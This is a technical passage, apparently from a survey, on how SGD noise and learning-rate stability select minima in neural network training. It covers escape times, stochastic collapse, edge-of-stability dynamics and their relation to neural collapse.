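In the long run, the share of time that SGD spends in a valley is proportional to the valley's escape time, which gives the flat valley in the example about 99.97% of the time. Doubling the batch size raises the ratio between the two escape times from about 3,000 to about 9 million, so less noise increases the long-run share of time spent in the flat valley. Noisier training finds flat minima more often only because real runs are short. A large-batch run may end before its first escape, and Xie and colleagues give this as the reason why large-batch training cannot search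 for flat minima in a realistic time.

The formula assumes that the loss is close to quadratic around the minimum and the saddle, that the weights spread out within a valley long before they leave it, and that the noise is small compared with the ridge. It therefore covers rare escapes but not the fast early phase of training. In 2020, Xie and colleagues tested it on a ten-dimensional mathematical function with several minima and on fully connected networks, most of them ten neurons wide, trained on four small datasets. They simulated each escape 100 times and found that the logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with B, 1/η and the inverse of the curvature, as predicted. These tests support the formula in small problems where the boundaries between valleys are clear. They are weak evidence about networks with millions of weights, whose minima often form connected families with no ridge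 between them.

Gradient noise also stops reflecting curvature at an exact fit. With squared error, the gradient from each example is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. If every error is zero, every example's gradient is zero, so there is no gradient noise even though the Hessian is not zero. SGD that exactly reaches such a point stays there, however sharp it is.

### Drift along a family of exact fits

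The noise persists if someone keeps changing the labels. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied SGD that adds a fresh random error of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to the target of every example at every step. They proved that, if the run starts close to an exact fit, it comes near a stationary point of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{noise}} R(\theta), \qquad \lambda_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B},$$

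where $R$ is approximately a quarter of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues when η is small. The constant $\lambda_{\text{noise}}$ is separate from weight decay, and it contains the same ratio η/B as the SDE.

This penalty arises because label noise makes the weights jitter around the minimum, with a variance of about $\lambda_{\text{noise}}/2$ in each curved direction. In a direction with curvature $h$, the jitter raises the average loss by $\frac{1}{2}h \cdot \lambda_{\text{noise}}/2 = \lambda_{\text{noise}}h/4$. Summing over all directions gives the penalty. The penalty is smaller where the loss is flatter, so the weights slowly drift towards flatter exact fits.

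The network with two weights and output $w_1w_2x$ is a simple example of the drift. Each update multiplies $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2r^2$, where $r$ is the error at that step, including the label noise. Without label noise, $r$ is zero everywhere on the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, and a run that has reached $(2, \frac12)$ stays there. With learning rate η = 0.1 and label noise of standard deviation σ = 1, the average of $r^2$ is a little above 1, so the difference shrinks by about 1% per step. After a few hundred steps the weights fluctuate around $(1,1)$, the flattest point on the curve.

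For larger learning rates, the exact penalty on a direction with curvature $h$ is $-\frac{1}{2\eta}\log(1-\eta h/2)$ before multiplying by $\lambda_{\text{noise}}$. It grows without limit as $h$ approaches $2/\eta$, so a large learning rate penalises the sharpest directions disproportionately. The theorem requires the learning rate to stay a fixed margin below the value at which the penalty becomes infinite.

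This is perhaps the clearest proof that noise can select a minimum, but it requires a kind of noise that ordinary training lacks. Damian and colleagues point out that plain minibatch SGD cannot leave a bad exact fit if it starts there. Weight decay changes this somewhat because it keeps the errors slightly above zero, so some gradient noise remains.

### Why noise attracts SGD to vanishing and identical neurons

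Stochastic collapse is a different effect that does not require an exact fit. Chen and colleagues start from invariant sets, which are regions of weight space that SGD cannot leave once inside, whatever the learning rate, batch size or order of the examples.

One type contains vanished neurons, whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If the activation function maps zero to zero, such a neuron outputs zero. The gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to that output, and the gradient for its incoming weights and bias is proportional to its outgoing weights. Both gradients are therefore zero, so no training example can change any of these parameters.

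In the other type of set, two neurons in one layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. They receive the same gradient from every example, so they remain identical. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and each pair has such a set.

Random initialisation practically never places the weights inside one of these sets, so this view depends on noise drawing them in. Within an invariant set, the gradient noise has no component that points out of the set, and the noise weakens as the weights approach it. In the talk *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, Ganguli (2023), one of the four researchers, compared the noise to temperature. It is hot away from the set, where random kicks move the weights about, and cold on the set, where weights that arrive stay.

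A simple example shows why this can overcome a force in the opposite direction. Suppose a quantity either grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% at each step, with equal probability. Its average grows by 5% per step. But one rise and one fall multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 100 steps a typical path has shrunk to about 0.5% of its starting value, while a few paths that grow very large keep the average high.

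Geometric Brownian motion is the continuous version of the game:

$$d\theta = \mu\,\theta\,dt + \zeta\,\theta\,d\xi_t .$$

The drift $\mu$ pushes $\theta$ away from zero if it is positive, and $\zeta$ is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to $\theta$ itself. The logarithm of $\theta$ obeys

$$d(\log\theta) = \left(\mu - \frac{\zeta^2}{2}\right)dt + \zeta\,d\xi_t .$$

The term $-\zeta^2/2$ comes from the curvature of the logarithm, which makes a fall in $\theta$ change $\log\theta$ more than a rise of the same size. If $\mu < \zeta^2/2$, $\log\theta$ drifts towards minus infinity and $\theta$ goes to zero, even though the average of $\theta$ grows whenever $\mu$ is positive.

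SGD can therefore settle at a point that is not a minimum of the loss. Chen and colleagues simulated the loss $\frac14(\theta^2-\mu)^2$ with $\mu = 1.5$, which has minima at about ±1.22 and a local maximum at zero. With noise proportional to $\theta$, the threshold is $\zeta = \sqrt{2\mu} \approx 1.73$. The paths gathered around the two minima at $\zeta = 0.1$ and around the local maximum at $\zeta = 2.5$.

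For a general loss with one weight and an invariant set at zero, the set attracts SGD if

$$\mathcal{L}''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0, \qquad D(\theta) = \frac{\eta}{2B}\,C(\theta).$$

With a larger η/B, SGD can therefore settle at a local maximum of the loss that is more sharply curved. For many weights, Chen and colleagues give only a sufficient condition, and it is local. It guarantees that weights which start close enough to the set stay close, but does not establish how often a random start comes that close.

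A point where two neurons are identical is usually a saddle of the training loss, because the loss could fall further if the neurons took on different roles. Strong noise can hold SGD at such a saddle. Ganguli suggested that this may explain why the Hessians of trained networks often have a few negative eigenvalues, which a minimum would not.

### A threshold for what a network learns

The condition becomes a concrete rule in a linear teacher-student model. Chen and colleagues pass random inputs through a teacher, a low-rank matrix, and add noise to its outputs. They then train a student with two layers of weights and no activation function on these data. The data contain modes, each of which pairs one direction in the inputs with one direction in the outputs. The strength $s$ of a mode is its singular value in the input-output correlation matrix. Strong modes come mainly from the teacher,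 while weak ones are mostly noise.

Chen and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs, gradient noise whose shape matches the modes, a student that starts out aligned with the modes, and equal weights in its two layers. Each mode then evolves separately. If $w$ is the student's weight for a mode in each layer, then

$$dw = w\,(s - w^2)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta}\,\zeta\,w\,d\xi_t ,$$

where $\zeta$ is now the amplitude of the gradient noise without the learning rate. When $w$ is small, the $w^2$ term hardly matters and the equation is geometric Brownian motion with drift $s$ and squared noise strength $\eta\zeta^2$. The student therefore never learns a mode if

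$$s < \frac{\eta\zeta^2}{2}.$$

With $\zeta^2 = 4$, a learning rate of 0.1 suppresses every mode weaker than 0.2, and a learning rate of 0.01 suppresses only those weaker than 0.02. Noise also shrinks the surviving modes, lowering the long-run average of $w^2$ from $s$ to $s - \eta\zeta^2/2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, a mode of strength 1 ends up at 0.8 on average. Weight decay on the student would have a similar effect, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that the average behaves at all times as it would under weight decay of strength $\eta\zeta^2/2$.

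Under this rule, the order of learning rates also matters. A mode of strength 0.1 lies between the two thresholds. At the higher rate, its $\log w^2$ typically falls by $\eta\zeta^2 - 2s = 0.2$ per unit of time, so after 1,000 steps, or 100 units, $w^2$ has shrunk by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 500 million. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, $\log w^2$ rises by only 0.16 per unit, and each step lasts a tenth as long, so $w^2$ needs about 12,500 steps to return to its initial value. A run that ends sooner never learns the mode, although it could have done so at the lower rate from the start.

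The noise in this model has a fixed amplitude, as it does with random label errors. In Ganguli's version for minibatches, η/B sets the threshold, so a smaller batch size should suppress modes just as a larger learning rate does.

### Learning-rate experiments on image networks

In 2023, Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth variant, because ReLU has additional symmetries that could make the measurement less clear. In each layer, they discarded the neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights had a norm below 10% of the layer's largest. They then grouped the remaining neurons, treating two as identical if their weights differed by less than 10% of their norms. The fraction of independent neurons is the number of groups divided by the total number of neurons in the layer, and a low fraction indicates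 strong stochastic collapse.

Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 for 100,000 steps at several learning rates and averaged the results over four random seeds. Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16 the fraction of independent neurons fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, so SGD seemed to leave much of the added width unused. In ResNet-18 the fraction went up and down from layer to layer, which they attribute to the skip connections making the conditions for an invariant set stricter.

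Every run in the sweep used weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. Weight decay pulls weak neurons towards zero and similar neurons towards each other, faster at a higher learning rate, so the sweep alone can't separate its effect from that of noise. A further experiment fixed the learning rate at 0.01 for VGG-16 and 0.02 for ResNet-18, and gave a random share of the examples in every batch wrong labels for 1,000,000 steps. More label noise also left fewer independent neurons, which makes it likely that noise contributes. However, varying the batch size did not produce the simple pattern that a pure η/B rule requires.

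In the learning-rate-drop experiment, the two networks were trained at a learning rate of 0.1, which was lowered to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps, with eight seeds. The training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by step 10,000. Networks trained longer at the high rate had fewer independent neurons at the drop and higher final test accuracy. This fits the calculation for the mode of strength 0.1, in which time at the high rate continues to have an effect after the loss has stopped falling. It doesn't prove that the loss of neurons improved accuracy, because longer training at the high rate also changes other things, including how long weight decay acts.

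### One-way jumps to lower rank

Stochastic collapse reduces the number of distinct neurons, and a related result concerns rank. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs*, studied networks with at least three weight matrices, no activation functions and weight decay. The task was matrix completion, where the network sees some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest. As in the deep unconstrained features model without ReLUs, the loss has local minima of different ranks. The ideal answer is the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with the visible entries, but gradient descent can get stuck at a minimum of higher rank.

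Wang and Jacot proved that SGD can move from higher-rank minima to lower-rank ones but not back. For each rank $r$, they define a region of weight space that contains the minima of rank $r$ or less. If weight decay and the learning rate are small enough, SGD has zero probability of leaving this region. For $r \geq 1$, it also eventually enters the region with probability one from any starting point.

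The first part of the proof shows that the rank cannot go back up. When a singular value of the product is small, the gradient of the fitting loss on it is tiny, because in a deep product every layer's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by the small values in the other layers. Weight decay then outweighs this gradient and shrinks the singular value further. The second part shows how the rank can fall. If SGD happens to draw its examples from the same $r$ columns of the matrix for a long time, only weight decay acts on the weights that serve the other columns, and they shrink until the network has rank $r$ or less.

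Such a streak has to last about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, so it is extremely rare. For a 10-by-10 matrix with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.001, that is 50,000 steps, and the probability that all of them avoid one particular column is around $10^{-2288}$. Wang and Jacot write that the waiting time "can easily be absurdly large". If the training code shuffles the data, every example appears once per epoch, so the streak can't last through a whole epoch.

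Their experiments show that jumps can happen much sooner. They used a 2-by-2 matrix with three visible entries,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & * \\ \epsilon & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank one only if the missing entry is $1/\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, gradient descent almost always fills in a small number instead and ends at rank two. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, three layers and λ = 0.1, SGD at a learning rate of 0.2 jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. The streak in the proof would need to last about 50 steps here, and even for the column with two visible entries the probability of that is only about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$, so the jump probably came about in some more likely way. Copies of the network that continued with low λ and η from a point before the jump ended at rank two, and copies from after the jump recovered the missing entry.

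Deeper networks were more likely to jump. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did. Wang and Jacot raised the learning rate and weight decay together, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of the learning rate. They also report difficulty finding a problem that SGD solves but gradient descent does not.

They argue that modelling SGD with a differential equation and studying where it settles in the long run is misleading, because a jump can't be undone. In the simplest such equation, which has noise of constant strength, every jump has a return path and the time spent at a minimum depends on its loss. In their theorem, that time depends on rank, and a run that lasted forever would end at rank one or lower, whether or not that fits the data. The objection is strongest against constant noise. In the equation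 that Chen and colleagues use, the noise vanishes on the invariant sets, so it too has regions that a path can't leave.

### Effective width collapse

A theorem in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) is often relevant to the same question, although noise plays a different part in it. Liang and colleagues proved what they call effective width collapse for two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay and squared-error loss, in the limit of infinite width. The incoming weights and biases of all the neurons line up along a finite number of directions. Neurons with the same direction bend the network's output in the same place, so a finite network can compute the same function as the infinitely wide one.

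The number of directions is at most $2P-1$, where $P$ is the number of ways a flat boundary can split the training inputs into two groups. No two learned directions can have the same pattern of active and inactive training points. For nine points in general position in a plane, $P = 37$ and the bound is 73. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 neurons on nine such points for 2,000,000 steps, and its neurons formed a few clusters, each less than 0.05 degrees wide. But the bound grows quickly with the number of examples and dimensions, and for a dataset like CIFAR-10 it is far larger than the width of any real network.

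η/B doesn't affect the result of this theorem. The proof adds Gaussian noise to the updates, takes the learning rate to zero as the width grows, and then lets the added noise go to zero. The added noise makes training converge to the same distribution of neurons from any initialisation. Weight decay and the shape of the ReLU give that distribution its structure, and Liang and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't depend on how SGD samples its data. The theorem is therefore good evidence that wide networks can end up with few distinct neurons, but weak evidence that minibatch noise is the cause.

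### What these results imply for neural collapse

Almost none of this work is about neural collapse. The escape-time formula and the label-noise theorem are about sharpness. Stochastic collapse and effective width collapse are about the number of distinct neurons, and the one-way jumps are about rank. Gradient noise isn't necessary for neural collapse, since full-batch training can also produce it.

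A small number of independent neurons does not show which arrangement of class averages a network has reached. DNC aligns every non-zero row of a weight matrix with a class average, so a layer with 512 neurons and ten classes needs only ten distinct neurons and could lose the remaining 98%. A low-rank solution could have a similarly small number of independent neurons. Telling the two apart would require measuring the rank of the matrix of class averages.

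The one-way jumps are the closest analogue to the competition between DNC and low-rank solutions. In both settings a run can get stuck at a local minimum of higher rank than necessary, and DNC is such a minimum. Wang and Jacot expect their theorem to extend to classification, with a streak of examples from the same $r$ classes replacing a streak from the same $r$ columns. If it does, noise could move a run from DNC to a lower-rank solution but not back.

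Such a streak would not occur in ordinary training. A batch of 128 images from ten equally common classes has about a 1.4 in a million chance of missing a particular class, and with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 this would have to happen in some 20,000 batches in a row. But smaller fluctuations might be enough to cause a jump, as in the 2-by-2 experiment. Jumps happen within a reasonable time only at a large learning rate, so if the noise view is right, raising the learning rate should make low-rank solutions more common and DNC rarer.

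## The view that the learning rate selects the minimum through stability

Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, but its learning rate still limits where it can end up. If a minimum is too sharp for the learning rate, each step overshoots it by more than the last, and training moves away even if it started very close. Raising the learning rate therefore shrinks the set of minima at which training can settle.

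### Why gradient descent cannot settle at a sharp minimum

Near a minimum $\theta^*$ the gradient is approximately $H(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $H$ is the Hessian at the minimum. One step of gradient descent then gives

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^* = (I-\eta H)(\theta_t-\theta^*).$$

Along a direction with curvature $h$, this reduces to the factor $1-\eta h$ from the comparison with the SDE. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive $h$ means $h < 2/\eta$. This must hold in every direction, so gradient descent can't settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$ unless its displacement along the sharp directions is exactly zero, which practically never happens from a random initialisation.

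For the two-weight network with loss $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, a learning rate of 0.5 puts the limit on sharpness at 4. The minimum at $(1,1)$ has sharpness 2, so it is stable. Near the minimum at $(2,\frac12)$, which has sharpness 4.25, each step multiplies the error by $1 - 0.5 \times 4.25 = -1.125$, so the error grows.

Suppose a run starts at $(2, 0.51)$, where the output is 0.02 too high. With a very small learning rate, it would barely move before stopping near $(2,\frac12)$. At a learning rate of 0.5, the error changes sign at every step and grows to about 0.2 after 25 steps. Meanwhile the weights become more equal, because every step with a non-zero error shrinks $w_1^2-w_2^2$, as happened with label noise. The oscillation then dies out, and the run settles at about $(1.86, 0.54)$, where the sharpness is 3.76.

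At this learning rate, gradient descent can settle only where $w_1$ is between about 0.52 and 1.93. At 0.8 the range narrows to 0.71 to 1.41, and at 1 only $(1,1)$ remains, which is exactly at the stability limit. Large learning rates therefore favour layers of similar size, even though the loss is zero everywhere on the curve and the run has no randomness.

Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, extended this analysis to networks with a family of minima. For any loss that depends only on the product $w_1w_2$, the drift along the family vanishes only where the two weights have equal size. Gan also proved that gradient descent converges to some point of the family if it starts close enough to a minimum whose sharpness is exactly $2/\eta$. The theorem requires a single sharpest direction, a sharpness that varies along the family, and higher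 derivatives for which a growing oscillation settles into a stable two-step cycle. Fully connected networks appear to meet this last condition, but no theory explains why.

### Training at the edge of stability

The limit matters in practice because full-batch gradient descent usually reaches it, as Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors found in 2021. The sharpness rises early in training, which they called progressive sharpening, and then hovers around $2/\eta$, a regime they named the edge of stability.

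Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) show a typical run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the training loss rose. The run moved into a flatter region instead of diverging, the oscillations died down, and the sharpness began to rise again. Similar cycles continued for the rest of training, while the loss fell overall.

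Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained the drop in sharpness in 2022 and called the mechanism self-stabilisation. Let $\bar\theta$ be the centre of the oscillation, $u$ the sharpest direction, $x$ the current displacement along it and $S$ the sharpness. Expanding the gradient around the centre gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar\theta + xu) \approx \nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar\theta) + xS(\bar\theta)\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta).$$

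The term $xSu$ changes sign with $x$ and produces the oscillation. The term $\frac12x^2\nabla S$ points the same way on both sides of the valley. Each update subtracts the gradient, so it also takes a small step, proportional to $x^2$, down the slope of the sharpness. Damian, Nichani and Lee proved, under assumptions about the loss near the path, that gradient descent stays close to a path on which the sharpness never exceeds $2/\eta$.

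According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), progressive sharpening occurs only when the sharpness at which training stabilises is higher than at initialisation and the effective learning rate allows the increase. While the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, gradient descent closely follows gradient flow, so two runs with different learning rates take nearly the same path, and stability gives no reason to expect them to reach different minima. Why sharpness tends to rise is still an open question.

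### Smooth models of an oscillating path

If training spends most of its time oscillating, gradient flow is a poor model of it. Cohen and colleagues therefore derived an equation for the average path, which they call the central flow. Over one swing, the displacement $x$ averages to zero but its square does not. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the average of $x^2$ and measuring time in steps gives

$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt} = -\eta\Big[\nabla\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta)\Big], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla \mathcal{L}\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

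Only this value of $\sigma^2$ keeps the sharpness constant at the limit. Substituting it removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness, so the path reduces the loss as far as it can while staying where $S \le 2/\eta$. Below the limit, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the equation is gradient flow.

The central flow is the strongest form of the stability view because it describes how the learning rate changes a run's path. Two runs from the same initialisation follow the same path until the one with the larger learning rate reaches its sharpness limit. That run then moves along the boundary set by the limit, while the other continues into sharper regions. Cohen and colleagues found that the central flow accurately predicted the long-run path on a variety of networks. However, their derivation is informal, covers only full-batch training, and imposes the sharpness limit based on experiments.

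Several models from 2026 avoid that last step. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, tracks the centre $\bar\theta$, the direction $u$ and the size $x$ of the oscillation:

$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt} = -\tfrac12\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta+xu)+\nabla\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta-xu)\big], \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \Big(S(\bar\theta)-\frac2\eta\Big)x.$$

A third equation turns $u$ towards the sharpest direction, and one step of gradient descent now lasts $\eta$ units of time. When the sharpness is above $2/\eta$, the oscillation grows and pushes the centre towards flatter regions, and when it is below, the oscillation shrinks and progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again. The sharpness therefore stays near $2/\eta$ although the equations do not constrain it to, and the learning rate appears in them only through $2/\eta$. In Marion's experiments, the model also reproduced the first overshoot of the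 sharpness, which the central flow averages out.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives the central flow as the exact limit of gradient descent on losses of the form $g+\varepsilon h$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Here $g$ is a steep valley and $\varepsilon h$ is a weak slope along its floor. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the weights swing from side to side at every step, a self-stabilisation cycle takes on the order of 100 steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 10,000. Only the movement along the valley remains in the limit. The derivation is a formal expansion, not a proof. It assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, and one can construct losses for which this fails.

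In November 2026, Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived central flow and a related model, rod flow, from a single function of two consecutive points:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\mathcal{L}(\theta')-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2.$$

Rod flow's stationary points are exactly those where gradient descent stays still or alternates between two points. Rod flow averages out only the oscillations, while central flow also averages out the self-stabilisation cycles. Regis and Chewi extended both models to momentum and to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the learning rate of each weight, and the models tracked real networks before and after they reached the edge of stability. The full-batch theory is therefore well supported, but most training uses minibatches.

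### What changes with minibatches

SGD stays at an exact fit if it lands exactly on one, but it may leave if it is only close. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, studied this with squared error. Near an exact fit, the strength of the noise is proportional to the loss, and the noise is concentrated in the directions of high curvature. A small disturbance raises the loss, which strengthens the noise, which raises the loss further. Counting only this effect, they obtained

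$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})] \;\ge\; \frac{\mu_0\,\eta^2\,\|H\|_F^2}{B}\;\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)].$$

Here $\|H\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The constant $\mu_0$ is a lower bound on how well the noise lines up with the curvature. If the fraction is above 1, the expected loss grows exponentially, so a minimum can be stable only if

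$$\|H\|_F \le \frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}}.$$

Full-batch gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, while SGD limits all of them together through the Frobenius norm. For example, a minimum with 100 eigenvalues of 10 has a sharpness of 10, well below the full-batch limit of 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, but its Frobenius norm is 100. With batches of 25 and $\mu_0 = 1$, SGD's limit on that norm is 50, and the expected loss at least quadruples at every step, rising at least a millionfold in ten steps. SGD leaves such a minimum much faster than it would by climbing over a ridge, which requires a rare sequence of noisy steps.

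Wu and colleagues proved the alignment for linear networks and for certain models with fixed random features, and measured it in others. In 2022 they also ran gradient descent to a minimum and then switched to SGD at the same learning rate, and the loss became large within about ten steps. For VGG and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the measured norms stayed within the bound and came close to it in some cases, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The bound depends on $\sqrt{B}/\eta$ rather than the noise scale, so doubling the learning rate and batch size together leaves the noise scale unchanged but lowers the bound by about 30%.

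The result concerns minima and so doesn't explain how sharp the landscape is while the loss is still falling. Under SGD, the full-batch sharpness levels off below $2/\eta$, and the smaller the batch, the lower the level. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a quantity that does level off at $2/\eta$, which they call Batch Sharpness:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}^\top\, H_{\mathcal{B}}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}\|^2\big]}.$$

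$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}$ and $H_{\mathcal{B}}$ are the loss and Hessian of one minibatch, and the averages are over all possible minibatches. Batch Sharpness is the typical curvature of a minibatch's loss along the direction of the step computed from that minibatch.

The sharpness of the loss on a mini-batch can be much larger than the full-batch sharpness, because averaging reduces curvature when different examples have different sharp directions. Suppose one example's loss has curvature 4 along the first axis and 0 along the second, and another's has the reverse. Their average has curvature 2 in every direction, but each batch of one example has curvature 4 along one axis. At a learning rate of 0.6, the largest stable curvature is 2/0.6 ≈ 3.33. Full-batch gradient descent therefore converges, but SGD with batches of one multiplies one coordinate by −1.4 at every step and diverges.

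Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch Sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there at every batch size. When they raised the learning rate partway through a run, the loss spiked and Batch Sharpness settled at the new limit, although the full-batch sharpness had stayed below both limits. They also proved that the minibatch gradients grow exponentially if Batch Sharpness is far enough above $2/\eta$.

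Another experiment counts against the differential equations of the noise view. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD, using batches of 16, with gradient descent plus artificial noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not keep the full-batch sharpness well below $2/\eta$. Only random reweighting of the training examples, which changes the Hessian from step to step as minibatches do, kept it there. These results are solid but cover only image classification with squared error and fixed learning rates.

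Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, calculated how far below $2/\eta$ the full-batch sharpness settles. To cancel progressive sharpening, the oscillation needs an average squared size of $2\alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of progressive sharpening and $\beta$ that of the push towards flatter regions. In full-batch training the sharpness has to reach $2/\eta$ to keep the oscillation going. Gradient noise keeps it going at a lower sharpness, and the balance gives

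$$S \approx \frac2\eta - \frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha},$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. Halving the batch size doubles $\sigma_u^2$ and therefore the gap, if nothing else changes. Liao and colleagues found good agreement on several networks trained on CIFAR-10. Andreyev and Beneventano, however, found no fixed power law between the gap and the batch size. The two findings are compatible if $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the noise depend on the path, but then the formula can't predict the final sharpness from the learning rate and batch size alone.

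An oscillating loss is also not enough to show that a run is at this edge. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that minibatch training can oscillate persistently for reasons unrelated to instability.

### From a stability limit to neural collapse

A limit on sharpness would favour neural collapse if less regular solutions exceeded it. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves such a result for networks that end in several linear layers, with no ReLU between them. The theorem covers the data and all the earlier layers, which the unconstrained features model leaves out.

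The first part of the theorem concerns NC1, the coinciding features of each class. It assumes that the network nearly fits its squared-error targets, that its weights and features are bounded, and that neighbouring linear layers are nearly balanced:

$$W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} \approx W_l W_l^\top.$$

With one weight per layer, this is the condition $w_1^2 = w_2^2$. To see why NC1 follows, suppose two cat photographs had different features just before the last weight matrix. The network gives both the same output, so the last matrix must map the difference between their features to zero. But balance implies that the previous layer produces features only in directions that the last matrix does not map to zero, so the difference must be close to zero.

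NC2 and NC3 also require a bound on the condition number of the linear layers. The condition number $\kappa$ of a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero singular value. Balanced layers share the same singular values, so if the product of $m$ layers has condition number $\kappa$, each layer has condition number $\kappa^{1/m}$. If $\kappa = 100$, for example, each layer's condition number is 10 with two layers and 1.58 with ten. With many layers, the last matrix therefore stretches all directions almost equally. Since the targets are perpendicular and of equal length, the class averages must be nearly so too, and the rows of the last matrix align with them.

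Stability at a large learning rate is one way to bound $\kappa$. Near an exact fit, the sharpness almost equals the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the outputs. If a run is stable at learning rate $\eta$, this eigenvalue is at most about $2/\eta$.

Uneven linear layers make the curvature large. Suppose that the layers above a certain point multiply one class direction by 10 and another by 0.1, so that $\kappa = 100$. To produce outputs of size 1, the features below must have sizes 0.1 and 10. A small change $\epsilon$ in the weight that feeds the large feature into the strongly amplified direction then moves the output by $10 \times 10 \times \epsilon = 100\epsilon$. In an even network, with all sizes equal to 1, the same change would move the output by $\epsilon$. The curvature is the square of this sensitivity,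 so it is $\kappa^2 = 10{,}000$ in the uneven network and 1 in the even one.

Every linear layer contributes a term of this kind, so the eigenvalue is at least a constant times the sum of the $\kappa^2$ values. If there are $m$ linear layers and the learning rate is $\eta_0/m$, this sum can't exceed a constant times $m/\eta_0$. At least one layer in the first half must therefore have a bounded $\kappa$, measured from that layer to the output. At least half of the linear layers come after it, so the last layer's condition number approaches 1 as $m$ grows. The bound on $\kappa$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta_0}$, so a learning rate four times as high halves it. The learning rate also has an upper limit, because every solution that nearly fits the data with bounded weights has an eigenvalue that grows in proportion to $m$.

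This chain depends on several assumptions:

- The network ends in linear layers, and many of them for NC2 and NC3. Ordinary classifiers have one.
- The loss is squared error, and the network nearly fits the data.
- The weights stay bounded as the network gets deeper.
- Training ends with sharpness below $2/\eta$. Jacot and colleagues take this from the edge-of-stability experiments, since a general proof doesn't exist.
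- The linear layers are balanced. Jacot and colleagues proved this for full-batch gradient descent with weight decay, a smooth activation function, a special initialisation and a first layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples.

The proof of balance also requires a small learning rate, while the stability argument requires a large one, so the two proofs don't cover the same training run. In practice, a learning rate schedule may satisfy both requirements. In the 2024 experiments of Jacot and colleagues, balance improved and then levelled off at the initial learning rate, and improved again after the rate dropped tenfold. The experiments also confirmed that NC2 in the last layer improves with more linear layers. They mainly varied depth at a learning rate of 0.001, so they support the theorem's structure but don't test whether a higher learning rate produces more collapse.

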